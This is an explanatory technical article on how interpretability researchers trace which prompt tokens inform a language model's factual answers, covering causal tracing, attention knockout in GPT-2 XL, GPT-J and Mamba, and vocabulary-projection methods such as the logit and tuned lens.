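# Attention knockout and residual-stream contributions: finding which tokens inform a language model's answer

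## How information from the prompt reaches the answer

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a model that has stored the fact gives "Seattle" a high probability. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such models, want to know which words of the prompt the answer depended on and how the information in those words reached it. They use two main kinds of measurement. Attention knockout blocks chosen connections between words and records how far the probability of the answer falls. Measures of contribution and enrichment estimate how much each word adds to the model's internal state and what that state then contains. Both depend on details of the transformer, the network design used in nearly all large language models.

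### The residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). For simplicity, we treat the Space Needle query as nine tokens, one per word.

The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and then passes all nine vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 of them. Each layer contains two sublayers: an attention sublayer and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes an update and adds it, so that at any one position the vector x after layer l is

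x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of the attention sublayer and m(l) is the output of the MLP. This running vector at one token position is the residual stream. Many papers call its value at a given layer a "hidden state" or a "representation". Because everything enters by addition, the final vector in GPT-2 XL is the original token vector plus 96 updates, and it makes sense to ask what each update contributed. (Real models also rescale the vector at each sublayer, a step that Geva and colleagues leave out of their equations as inessential to their analysis.)

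To predict the next token, the model uses only the last token's residual stream after the last layer. It multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row for each entry in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2, which gives every possible next token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to one.

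In the example, the probability of "Seattle" depends directly on only the vector at "of". That vector starts as the stored entry for a common preposition, which contains nothing about towers or cities. By the final layer it has to favour "Seattle" over every other city, so the information that singles out Seattle must have come from elsewhere in the prompt.

### Why only attention can carry it

The MLP cannot fetch that information. Its output is

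m(l) = W₂ σ( W₁ ( a(l) + x(l−1) ) )

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of trained weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Every term on the right belongs to the same position as the output. The MLP at "of" can transform what is already in the residual stream at "of", and it can add facts held in its own weights, but it has no access to the vector at "Needle". Some models, such as the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, run the two sublayers in parallel, so the MLP works from x(l−1) alone. The restriction to one position still holds.

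Attention does read across positions. Call the position that receives the information the reading position, i, and the earlier token it draws on the source token, j. (Geva and colleagues use "source" for the reading position, which can cause confusion.) From the residual streams as they stood after the previous layer, the model computes a query vector qᵢ for the reading position, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ for each source token. It then calculates

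sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + Mᵢⱼ

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ)

aᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ O

The first line scores how well the query matches each key, where d is the length of those vectors. The second line, again a softmax, turns these scores into the attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which sum to one for each reading position. The third line uses an output matrix O to convert the value vectors back to the size of the residual stream, then adds them up in proportion to their weights. A layer does this several times in parallel with different trained matrices. Each copy is called an attention head, and the outer sum runs over the heads h.

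The term M is the causal mask, which equals zero when the source token is at or before the reading position and minus infinity when the source token comes later. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight.

Because of the mask, the residual stream at "Needle" cannot contain information from "is located in the city of", which comes after it. Any facts the model retrieves there are therefore the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for the tower's city or its height. "Needle" is also the only position inside the name from which attention can reach the whole name, which is why Geva and colleagues concentrate on the subject's last token. The position at "of" can read all nine tokens, either directly or through intermediate tokens that have already taken in information from "Needle".

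### The factual queries

Most of the experiments use queries with the same three parts. The subject is the entity the query is about ("The Space Needle"), the relation is what the query asks about it ("is located in the city of"), and the attribute is the correct answer ("Seattle"). Some papers call the attribute the "object". Experimenters often treat every token outside the subject as part of the relation and count only the first token of the attribute, so "Wash" can stand for "Washington".

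The standard collection of prompts comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). They took fact templates from CounterFact, their larger dataset, and let GPT-2 XL continue each one by always choosing the most probable next token. If the continuation named the correct attribute before any other capitalised word, they kept the text up to that point as a prompt. The file that the Bau Lab distributes holds 1,209 prompts, numbered 0 to 1208, although it is named "known_1000" and the lab's directory describes it as 1,000 prompts. Meng and colleagues averaged over a random sample of 1,000, while later studies mostly use the full set.

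Many of the records contain only a subject and a relation, such as "Vinson Massif is located in the continent of", with the attribute "Antarctica". Others include extra words that GPT-2 XL generated before the answer, such as "Deutsche Bahn formed in 1883, and the first train to", with the attribute "Berlin", and "Goodreads owner, and former", with the attribute "Amazon". In these prompts, the tokens outside the subject do more than state a relation, so a measurement that assigns them all to "the relation" is less precise than it appears.

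GPT-2 XL gets all of these queries right by construction, but a right answer need not come from parametric memory, which is what the model can recall from its trained weights. For example, a model can guess that a person with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) found that shortcuts like this could explain the answers to 510 of the 1,209 queries. In 335 of the 510, the wording alone was enough of a cue, because the same answer stayed among the model's ten most probable when "he", "she" or "it" replaced the subject. Another 155 fitted a bias from the name, and 20 fitted both. Of the 1,209 queries, 478 looked like exact recall. About 365 concerned subjects with so few Wikipedia page views that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact, and this group overlaps with the 510. The figure of 478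 may be too high, since the dataset has one wording per fact and Saynova and colleagues need several to detect a lucky guess.

### Activation patching and causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used the queries in an experiment on where a model stores its facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching, in which the experimenter copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes. Causal tracing takes three runs.

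1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt, and the experimenter saves the residual stream at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which entity the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays in place, but at one position and one layer the experimenter puts back the vector saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation then continues as usual.

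The indirect effect of the restored state is a difference of two probabilities:

indirect effect = P(answer, restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

A large value means this single vector carried enough information to restore part of the answer's probability. The value is judged against the total effect, P(answer, clean) − P(answer, corrupted). On the 1,000 sampled prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and Meng and colleagues report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

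They found two places where restoration worked well. One was the last token in the final layers. This is unsurprising, since restoring the very last vector brings back the original prediction completely. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15. (Their appendix gives 15.0% as the restored probability at this peak, which would imply an effect of only 6.5 points. The two figures do not agree.)

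Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLP and attention sublayers separately. Restoring a single sublayer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32. From this pattern, they hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the Space Needle at "Needle", and attention in higher layers copies the result to "of".

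Meng and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports the same for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. But *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the averaging and found the pattern less stable than the original paper suggested. Individual prompts can also depart from it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is the first word, which already identifies Microsoft.

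Mixing different kinds of queries is a more serious problem, because the average can show a mechanism that most of the individual cases do not share. When Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on separate sets of prompts, a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token appeared only for exact recall. Guesses depended heavily on late layers at the last token, and no position was decisive for shortcut answers. Yet a blend with only a third of its prompts from exact recall still produced the familiar middle-layer peak.

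The noise has to be strong enough to damage the answer. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation at three times that of the token vectors; with much weaker noise, the gap between the clean and corrupted runs was too small to study. Several later studies divide the indirect effect by the total effect. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), for example, reports recovery on a scale from 0 (no improvement on the corrupted run) to 100% (a full return to the clean probability). On that scale, the 8.7 points above would be a recovery of about 47%, because the noise removed 18.6 points.

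Causal tracing locates states that hold useful information but does not show which connection the information travelled along. Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to test that separately.

### Two meanings of "enrichment"

The literature uses the word "enrichment" for two different events. Geva and colleagues use it to mean subject enrichment, the build-up of facts about the subject in the residual stream at the subject's last token. In the example, the vector at "Needle" gradually comes to encode many things connected with the tower, including Seattle. The early MLP sublayers add most of this information, and the causal mask prevents the relation, which comes after the subject, from affecting it.

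*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a different sense. It examines whether the last token's residual stream "gets enriched" by the subject or by other tokens, meaning that attention writes information into it from earlier positions. In the example, this last-token enrichment is the transfer into "of".

A model can retrieve facts about the subject without the last token using them. Suppose the prompt opens with a passage that already mentions Seattle. The vector at "Needle" in the query might still come to encode facts about the tower, while the last token takes its answer from the passage. A finding that the subject contributes little to the last token would therefore show only that the last token made little use of information from the subject, not that the model had failed to retrieve any.

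### Why attention weights do not settle the matter

Even if attention is the only route, the attention weights alone don't show how much each source token adds. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) gives the contribution of source token j as the weight times the value vector times the output matrix, summed over heads. For example, a head's weights sum to one across the source tokens, and it might give "The" a weight of 0.90 and "Needle" a weight of 0.05. If the value vector times the output matrix has length 0.1 for "The" and length 10 for "Needle", the contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so "Needle" adds over five times as much.

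This problem arises in practice because of attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant to it, and the surplus tends to collect on the same few tokens. If a model adds no start-of-text marker, the first token of the example is "The", which is part of the subject, so summing the weights over "The Space Needle" would count the sink as attention to the subject.

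By layer 30, the residual stream at "city" holds more than the word itself, and may include information about the tower picked up from "Needle" several layers earlier. A high attention weight on "city" could therefore reflect information that came indirectly from the subject. A contribution can also be large without affecting the choice between Seattle and another city, since the last token needs information about grammar and the type of word to come as well. Contribution norms, which measure the length of the vector each token adds, account for the value vectors but don't solve either problem. An experimenter has to interfere with a particular connection to find out whether the answer depends on it.

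## Attention knockout: blocking a path and measuring the loss

Geva and colleagues took the idea of a knockout from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to find out what it does. In a transformer, they block attention between token positions. For example, they might stop "of", the last token of the Space Needle query, from attending to "Needle" in a certain range of layers. If the probability of "Seattle" then drops sharply, the model was using information that normally passes from "Needle" to "of" in those layers.

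### The procedure

The experimenter first runs the prompt normally and records the probability of the answer, p_base. The intervention has seven steps.

1. Choose the reading position i. In studies of factual recall this is usually the last token.
2. Choose the source tokens j to block, for example all the tokens of the subject.
3. Choose a window of k consecutive layers, centred on some layer l.
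4. Choose the attention heads. Geva and colleagues block every head in the window.
5. In those layers and heads, set the mask entry Mᵢⱼ to minus infinity for each chosen source token, before the softmax.
6. Run the same prompt again and record the new probability of the same answer, p_knockout.
7. Compute the relative change, 100 × (p_knockout − p_base) / p_base.

The formula in step 7 appears in this form in *Map the Flow* (2025), which applies the method to models that answer questions about videos. The experimenter then moves the window up one layer and repeats the last three steps, which gives a curve of lost probability against depth for each group of source tokens. With 48 layers, three groups of tokens and 1,209 queries, the main experiment on GPT-2 XL takes about 174,000 runs.

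Step 5 extends the causal mask to hide some earlier tokens as well as the later ones. *VLA-Trace* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, points out that the extra mask entries can therefore remove only tokens that the reading position would otherwise have seen. *Back to the Question* (2026) notes that the blocked position receives nothing through the source token's value vector, while the model's parameters and all its other attention links stay unchanged. Information from the source token can still reach the blocked position indirectly through those other links. When "of" cannot attend to "Needle", it can still attend to "city", which can attend to "Needle".

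An experimenter can close such detours by blocking more reading positions. *Back to the Question* studies how distracting images cause errors in models that take both images and text. One of its knockouts stops only the last prompt position from reading the distracting image, and another stops every position outside that image from reading it. Experimenters can also block reading at positions other than the last. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a model chooses among options that each have a marker, a name and a description. The paper blocks the link from a marker to its own option's name, or from a name to its description. As a control, it also blocks other kinds of link in the same layers, because a knockout changes the computation and not just the input.

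The relative change needs careful interpretation because it hides the size of the absolute change. Falls from 0.40 to 0.16 and from 0.05 to 0.02 are both changes of −60%, although the first is a loss of 24 percentage points and the second only 3. Relative figures still make sense for these queries because the model often gives even a correct answer a modest probability, which averaged 27% for GPT-2 XL. But a fall can't exceed 100%, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.95 counts as +1,800%, so a few queries with a low starting probability could dominate an average if a knockout raises that probability. A large fall also may not change the model's answer. "Seattle" could drop from 0.50 to 0.20 and still be the most probable next word.

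### What happens to the remaining attention

Blocking a token also changes how much weight the reading position puts on the remaining tokens. One of the prompts that Geva and colleagues use as an illustration is "The headquarter of WWE is in". Suppose that in one head, the last token ("in") puts a weight of 0.60 on the first token ("The"), 0.20 on the subject ("WWE"), 0.10 on the words of the relation and 0.10 on itself. These weights are invented, but a large weight on the first token is typical of an attention sink.

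Blocking the subject sets its attention weight to zero, and the softmax divides the other exponentials by a smaller sum than before. The remaining weights previously added up to 0.80 and must now add up to 1, so each grows by a factor of 1 / 0.80 = 1.25.

| Source token | Normal run | Attention knockout | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Subject | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20, on a vector of zeros |
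| Relation | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Last token itself | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

If the blocked tokens held a total weight of b, the softmax divides every remaining weight by 1 − b. Blocking the subject therefore increases the other weights by about 5% in a head that gave it a weight of 0.05, and tenfold in a head that gave it 0.90. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) also shows, for its own masks, that using minus infinity inside the softmax is equivalent to multiplying the finished weights by zero or one and then renormalising them.

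This arithmetic is exact only in the first layer of the window. In later layers, the residual stream at "in" differs from that of the normal run, so the model computes different queries for that position and gets different attention scores even for the unblocked tokens.

The last column of the table shows value zeroing, an alternative from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023). This method replaces the source token's value vector with zeros and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The subject keeps its weight of 0.20 but contributes nothing, and the other tokens contribute exactly what they did before. (Setting the subject's weight to zero after the softmax would have the same result.) Geva and colleagues describe the two methods as equivalent in their blocking effect. This is true of the subject's own contribution, but attention knockout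 also rescales the contributions of the other tokens. In our single head, the output under attention knockout is 1.25 times the output under value zeroing, so the two vectors differ only in length. Once a layer adds up many heads, each with its own factor, the directions differ as well. We return to whether this rescaling can mislead an experimenter when we discuss what a fall in probability proves.

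Mohebbi and colleagues instead wanted to score, layer by layer, how much one token's representation draws on another's. They worked with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, encoders that can read the words on both sides of a gap. They zeroed the value vector of token j in every head of a layer, computed the layer's new output at token i, and took its cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two vectors) from the normal output. They zeroed only the value vector because deleting the token's whole vector from the layer's input would also change its query and key, and therefore the attention pattern they were trying to study.

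They tested the score on sentences in which one word determines the grammar of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". Value zeroing picked out these decisive words better than the methods they compared it with, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. They also compared the scores, combined over all layers, with the probability lost when each input word was blanked out. The rank correlation was 0.26 for pre-trained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. These were the best results of any method tested (raw attention had −0.10 and −0.07), but they are still low. A token can change a representation a lot without affecting the prediction much, so it helps that attention knockout measures the answer's probability directly.

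### Results on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-2 XL with the 1,209 queries described earlier, and on GPT-J with 1,199 queries selected in the same way. Each model answered all of its own queries correctly. This matters because we would learn little from a drop in the probability of "Seattle" if the model was never going to answer "Seattle". But it also means the results cover only correct predictions, and we can't use them to learn what goes wrong when a model gives a false answer.

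The windows spanned nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five of the 28 layers in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each model. Each knockout blocked the last token's attention to the subject tokens, to the other tokens before it, or to itself.

Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this loss peaked at earlier layers. This suggests that in the Space Needle query, "of" first takes in the words that ask for a city and then draws on "The Space Needle". The order is plausible because the vector at "Needle" is the same whatever the prompt asks next, so the model can select the relevant fact only at a later position that has information about both the tower and the question.

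In some queries, such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", much of the relation comes before the subject. Geva and colleagues compared these with queries that put the subject first and found that information from the subject reached the last token in the same range of layers in both groups. But blocking the relation did more damage when it came before the subject, and the damage extended across nearly all the layers.

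They suspected that this had more to do with the first position in the prompt than with the relation. In GPT-like models, blocking attention to the first token usually lowers the answer's probability substantially, whatever that token is. They repeated the main experiment without blocking attention to the first token. The two peaks appeared again in the same order, but smaller. The largest drop from blocking the subject went from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the non-subject tokens around layers 5 to 20 had consistently lowered the probability by about 20%, but the drop was less than 5% when the first token was left unblocked.

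A good part of the original effect therefore came from blocking the first token, so 40% is the safer figure for the subject. It could be somewhat too low, because when a prompt opens with a one-token name, leaving the first token unblocked leaves the whole subject unblocked. In "The Space Needle is located in the city of", only "The" is left unblocked.

In another variation, Geva and colleagues blocked attention to all the subject tokens except one in GPT-2 XL. When the last subject token stayed open, the prediction usually remained intact. When only the first subject token or the one before the last stayed open, the prediction's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. So the prompt's last token gets the information it needs mainly from "Needle", and hardly at all from "The" or "Space". This fits with the causal tracing result and with subject enrichment.

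Geva and colleagues also looked for the same order without blocking attention. For each token and layer, they multiplied the token's vector by the gradient of the answer's score, which approximates how much that vector contributes to the score. In "Beats Music is owned by", the word "owned" mattered in the first few layers and then faded, apparently because its information moved to the last position. Averaged over the dataset, the subject tokens stayed relevant until about two thirds of the way through the network, while the tokens after them were relevant only in the early layers. However, Mohebbi and colleagues found gradients unreliable for comparing layers, because in their tests the gradient scores rose steadily towards the input regardless of what the layers did. The subject's late relevance runs against that tendency, but the early relevance of the tokens after it does not, so the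 gradients support the finding about the subject more strongly.

### Why the experimenters block a window of layers

Blocking attention at a single layer often has little effect, even when the link is important. Anything that "of" took from "Needle" at layer 29 is already in its residual stream at layer 30, where a block can no longer remove it. If the block at layer 30 keeps new information from reaching "of", layer 31 may still bring most of it, since the vector at "Needle" is still there. Blocking several consecutive layers prevents more of this transfer. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that a window of layers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since information can still leak across before the window begins.

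Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows caused larger drops in the answer's probability, and blocking the relation still had its effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject. But with a single-layer window in GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation made no noticeable difference at any depth, so testing only single layers would have missed the last token's use of the relation. The researchers suggest that the model processes this information over several layers and can do without any one of them.

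A wide window makes the location less certain. If the curve is lowest at layer 30 with a window of nine layers, the experimenter blocked layers 26 to 34, and the decisive transfer could lie in any of them or be spread across them. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) compared several window sizes and saw smooth, diffuse curves with large windows and short spikes at particular layers with small ones. A window of fixed width also covers a larger share of a small model. In their smallest models, nine layers were 37.5% of the network, and the knockouts did much more damage than in larger models. With smaller windows, the small models' results looked more like those of the large ones.

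"A fall of 60%" means little without the window size, because two experimenters using different window sizes could correctly report very different numbers for the same model. Recent studies have not settled on one width. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), which examines models that combine text with other kinds of input, blocks three layers at a time and reports that its results hold across window sizes. *Deneb-Vritra* moves a four-layer window two layers at a time, and also blocks all layers at once. Blocking every layer closes the direct link completely but gives no information about depth.

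### How this differs from causal tracing

In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject and looked for vectors that could restore the answer. A knockout leaves the subject intact. The model computes the vector at "Needle" as usual, and the experimenter only stops "of" from attending to it. As Geva and colleagues put it, causal tracing shows where critical information is located, and a knockout shows where it propagates.

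In GPT-2 XL, restoring the vector at the subject's last token worked best around layer 15, whereas blocking attention to the subject did the most damage in the middle-upper layers. The layers differ because a restored vector stays in the residual stream, where the prompt's last token can attend to it many layers later. The facts about the tower can therefore be in place at layer 15 but reach "of" only in much later layers.

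Meng and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a knockout. While restoring a vector at the subject's last token, they held the outputs of the later MLPs at that position at their scrambled values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while the effect of restoring them in higher layers depended little on the MLPs. They found no such contrast when they did the same to the attention sublayers. But these interventions remove the processing at one position, and none isolates the link between "Needle" and "of".

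The figures are also in different units: causal tracing results are in percentage points, while knockout results are a share of the starting probability. On the knockout scale, the noise that Meng and colleagues added to the subject removed about 69% of the answer's average starting probability. The largest drop from blocking the last token's attention to the subject was 60%, or 40% when the first token was left open. This is only a rough comparison, because a ratio of two averages is not the same as an average over queries. Still, it suggests that nine layers of direct attention account for a large part of what the subject contributes to the answer, but not all of it.

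### Models without softmax attention

If these patterns came from the softmax, or from some other peculiarity of attention, they should disappear in a model built differently. Mamba is a family of language models that has no attention heads. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, describe its layers. Each one adds its output to a residual stream, as in a transformer, but it brings in information from earlier tokens through a convolution and a running memory, and a gate regulates the flow. If s(t) stands for the memory at token t, u(t) for the input and y(t) for the output, the memory works as follows:

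s(t+1) = A(t) s(t) + B(t) u(t)

y(t) = C(t) s(t)

The matrix A determines how much of the old memory remains after each step, B determines what the current token adds to it, and C determines what the model reads from it at that token. In Mamba, all three can change with the token, so the model can keep information about one word and gradually lose information about another.

Mamba has no obvious link to cut, because every later token draws on the same memory. Deleting "Needle" from that memory would hide the word from "city" as well as from "of". Sen Sharma and colleagues said that this kind of intervention does not transfer easily to Mamba. According to Endy and colleagues, Sen Sharma's group settled for blocking a token's information from all later tokens at once.

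Endy and colleagues found a way to cut the link between a single pair of tokens. If we trace the memory back through its steps, we can write the output at position i as a sum with one term for each earlier token j. That term is the input u(j) multiplied by C(i), by the A matrices of the steps in between, and by B(j). The combined factor acts as an attention weight, and the experimenter can set it to zero for one pair of tokens without changing it for the others. The A matrices affect how quickly a token's contribution shrinks. If the memory were a single number and A were 0.9 at every step, 59% of the contribution would remain after five steps. If A were 0.1, only 0.001% would remain.

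The reinterpretation is even more direct for the second generation, Mamba-2, because its layers are mathematically a form of linear attention (attention without a softmax). The standard software uses faster methods that get the output without computing the table of weights, so Endy and colleagues rewrote the layer to build the table explicitly.

Knockout in Mamba differs from the transformer version in two ways that affect the comparison. Mamba has no softmax, so setting one weight to zero does not increase the others, and the operation resembles value zeroing more than the knockout that Endy and colleagues applied to GPT-2. The knockout also does not block the convolution. Endy and colleagues list the convolution among the operations that act on each token separately, but in the equations that Sen Sharma and colleagues give, it also takes in earlier tokens, so some information could still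 pass between positions.

Endy and colleagues used a window of nine layers and 672 CounterFact queries that all the main models answered correctly. They tested three sizes each of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, along with Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model with the Mamba-1 architecture. Blocking the last token's access to each group of tokens had the following effects.

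| Blocked tokens | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Clear fall in the late-middle layers | Clear fall in the late-middle layers | Clear fall in the late-middle layers |
| Relation | Large fall in the early layers, fading later | Fall in the later layers, then a sharp rise | Fall in the later layers, then a rise |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Fall, then a sharp rise in the last layers | No comparable dependence |
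| First token | Strong effect | No strong effect | No strong effect |

The subject pattern held in every model they tested, at roughly 70% of the depth in the Mamba models. It also held in five more recent transformers, three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. The patterns were much the same when they gave each model all the queries it answered correctly, instead of the shared 672. The late transfer from the subject therefore doesn't depend on the softmax or on one particular set of facts.

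Sen Sharma and colleagues had already found a compatible result using activation patching in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1. Across 400 facts, they replaced the subject with another (such as Michael Jordan with Pelé) and restored individual states from the original run. The outputs of the convolution and memory, which bring in information from earlier tokens, mattered only in the later layers at the last token, much like attention outputs in GPT models.

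In GPT-2, the last token depends on the relation in the first layers, but in the Mamba models it does so only in late layers. The order that Geva and colleagues found, relation first and subject second, may therefore be specific to transformers rather than general to factual recall. Blocking the first token of "Where is South by Southwest? It is located in" had a strong effect in GPT-2 but not in either Mamba model. Nearly all the Llama and Mistral models also showed the effect. This supports the view that attention sinks arise because attention weights have to sum to one. It is also another reason to prefer the 40% figure for GPT-2 XL, because the larger figure includes an effect that has little to do with the subject.

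Endy and colleagues found that blocking the last token's link to itself across the final nine layers of Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Using smaller windows, they traced the rise in Mamba-1 to the last layer. The model had already answered all of these queries correctly, so the knockout made it far more confident but did not correct any mistakes. Endy and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. The last layer may normally use this link to spread some probability over other words, but nobody has tested this. The result shows that blocked links do not always carry support for the answer, and that an average over queries can combine losses with gains.

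Mamba's structure also makes it possible to block only some of the information passing between two tokens. Each component of a layer's input, which Endy and colleagues call a feature, has its own memory with its own rate of decay. They ranked the features by this rate and blocked only some of them between the subject and the last token. Blocking the slowest-decaying third of the features did about as much damage as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest-decaying third did almost none. This is unsurprising, since a feature that loses nine tenths of its content at every step has almost nothing left of "Needle" by the time the model reaches "of".

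## What the representation of the subject holds

The fall in probability under attention knockout shows that information moves from "Needle" to "of" in the middle-upper layers, but not what that information is. The vector at "Needle" might already encode Seattle, or it might only identify the tower, leaving later layers to find the city. Geva and colleagues investigated this by translating vectors inside the model into words, then removing parts of the computation to find out where the words came from.

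### Reading a vector as words

The model's output matrix, which turns the last token's final vector into scores for the next word, also works on vectors from other positions and layers, since they all have the same number of entries (1,600 in GPT-2 XL). An experimenter can multiply any of them by this matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores. This is vocabulary projection. Many researchers call it the logit lens, a name that comes from a blogger writing as nostalgebraist, in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. (A logit is a score before the softmax.)

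Geva and colleagues projected the vector at the last token of "Mark Messier", a Canadian ice hockey player, and removed common words and word fragments from the resulting lists. At layer 25 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens included "Jr", "Sr", "era" and "Clarence". By layer 35, the list began with "Hockey" and included "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers". "Jr" probably ranks high because it often follows a name, and the model predicts the next word at this position too. The later list has more to do with Messier, but it also includes the Islanders and the Leafs, teams he never played for. So the projection brings out words associated with the subject, not all of which are facts about it.

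This isn't guaranteed to work. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer, which would lose no information but make the projections meaningless. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so it can easily leave most of that vector unchanged. Training also favours small weights, which encourages computations to be spread over many small steps. The vectors in the middle of the network therefore tend to use roughly the same coordinates as the final one.

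### Why the early layers are hard to read

The final vector at any position equals the vector at layer l plus all the updates that come after it:

x(L) = x(l) + Σ ( a(n) + m(n) ), summed over layers n = l+1 to L

where L is the last layer. Projecting x(l) amounts to setting the whole sum to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, object that the updates may not be zero even on average, so the model may rely on a constant shift that the projection leaves out. They also found that the coordinates drift. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, the way the entries of the vectors vary together became less similar the further apart two layers were. Early layers have the most updates missing and are furthest from the layer for which the model learned its output matrix.

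The projection's errors can be large. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position. Belrose and colleagues also compared the average probability the projection gave each token with the average from GPT-Neo's real output. The two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The projection works reasonably well for GPT-2, the model used in most of the experiments below.

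Even in GPT-2, a vector can contain information that the projection does not reveal. *interpreting GPT* describes a prompt that contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". The model correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks high only in the very last layers, although the information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the model earlier. *PatchLens* (2026) notes more generally that information a model relies on later may never appear among the top tokens, so a word's absence from them is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

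Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction before the projection:

TunedLens(x(l)) = projection of ( A(l) x(l) + b(l) )

The tuned lens corrects the residual stream at each layer before decoding it, using a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l) trained separately for each layer to match the model's final output as closely as possible. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied it to four models, including GPT-2 XL. After the first layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, and almost 80% of those guesses had changed by the final layer. So even with the correction, early layers mostly yield common words.

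The tuned lens is also a poor fit for the question about "Needle" because it is trained to predict the next word at that position, which is more likely to be "is" than "Seattle". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also objects that the learned correction may hide intermediate steps by making every layer resemble the final prediction. Geva and colleagues used the plain projection instead.

### The attributes rate

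Lists like the one for Messier are suggestive, but we can't use them to compare layers. Geva and colleagues therefore defined the attributes rate, which counts how many of the top tokens plausibly relate to the subject. They built a list of candidate words for each subject as follows.

1. Retrieve 100 paragraphs from English Wikipedia with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The query is the subject's name.
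2. Keep only paragraphs that contain the exact name in the text or in a title. Without this step, a search for the 2020 Summer Olympics would also bring in paragraphs about the 2004 games.
3. Split the remaining paragraphs into tokens, and remove duplicates, common words such as "the", and tokens of fewer than three characters.

For GPT-2 XL, this left about 58 paragraphs and 1,154 candidate tokens per subject on average. If T is the set of the 50 highest-scoring tokens in a projection and C is the candidate list, then

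attributes rate = 100 × (number of tokens in both T and C) / 50

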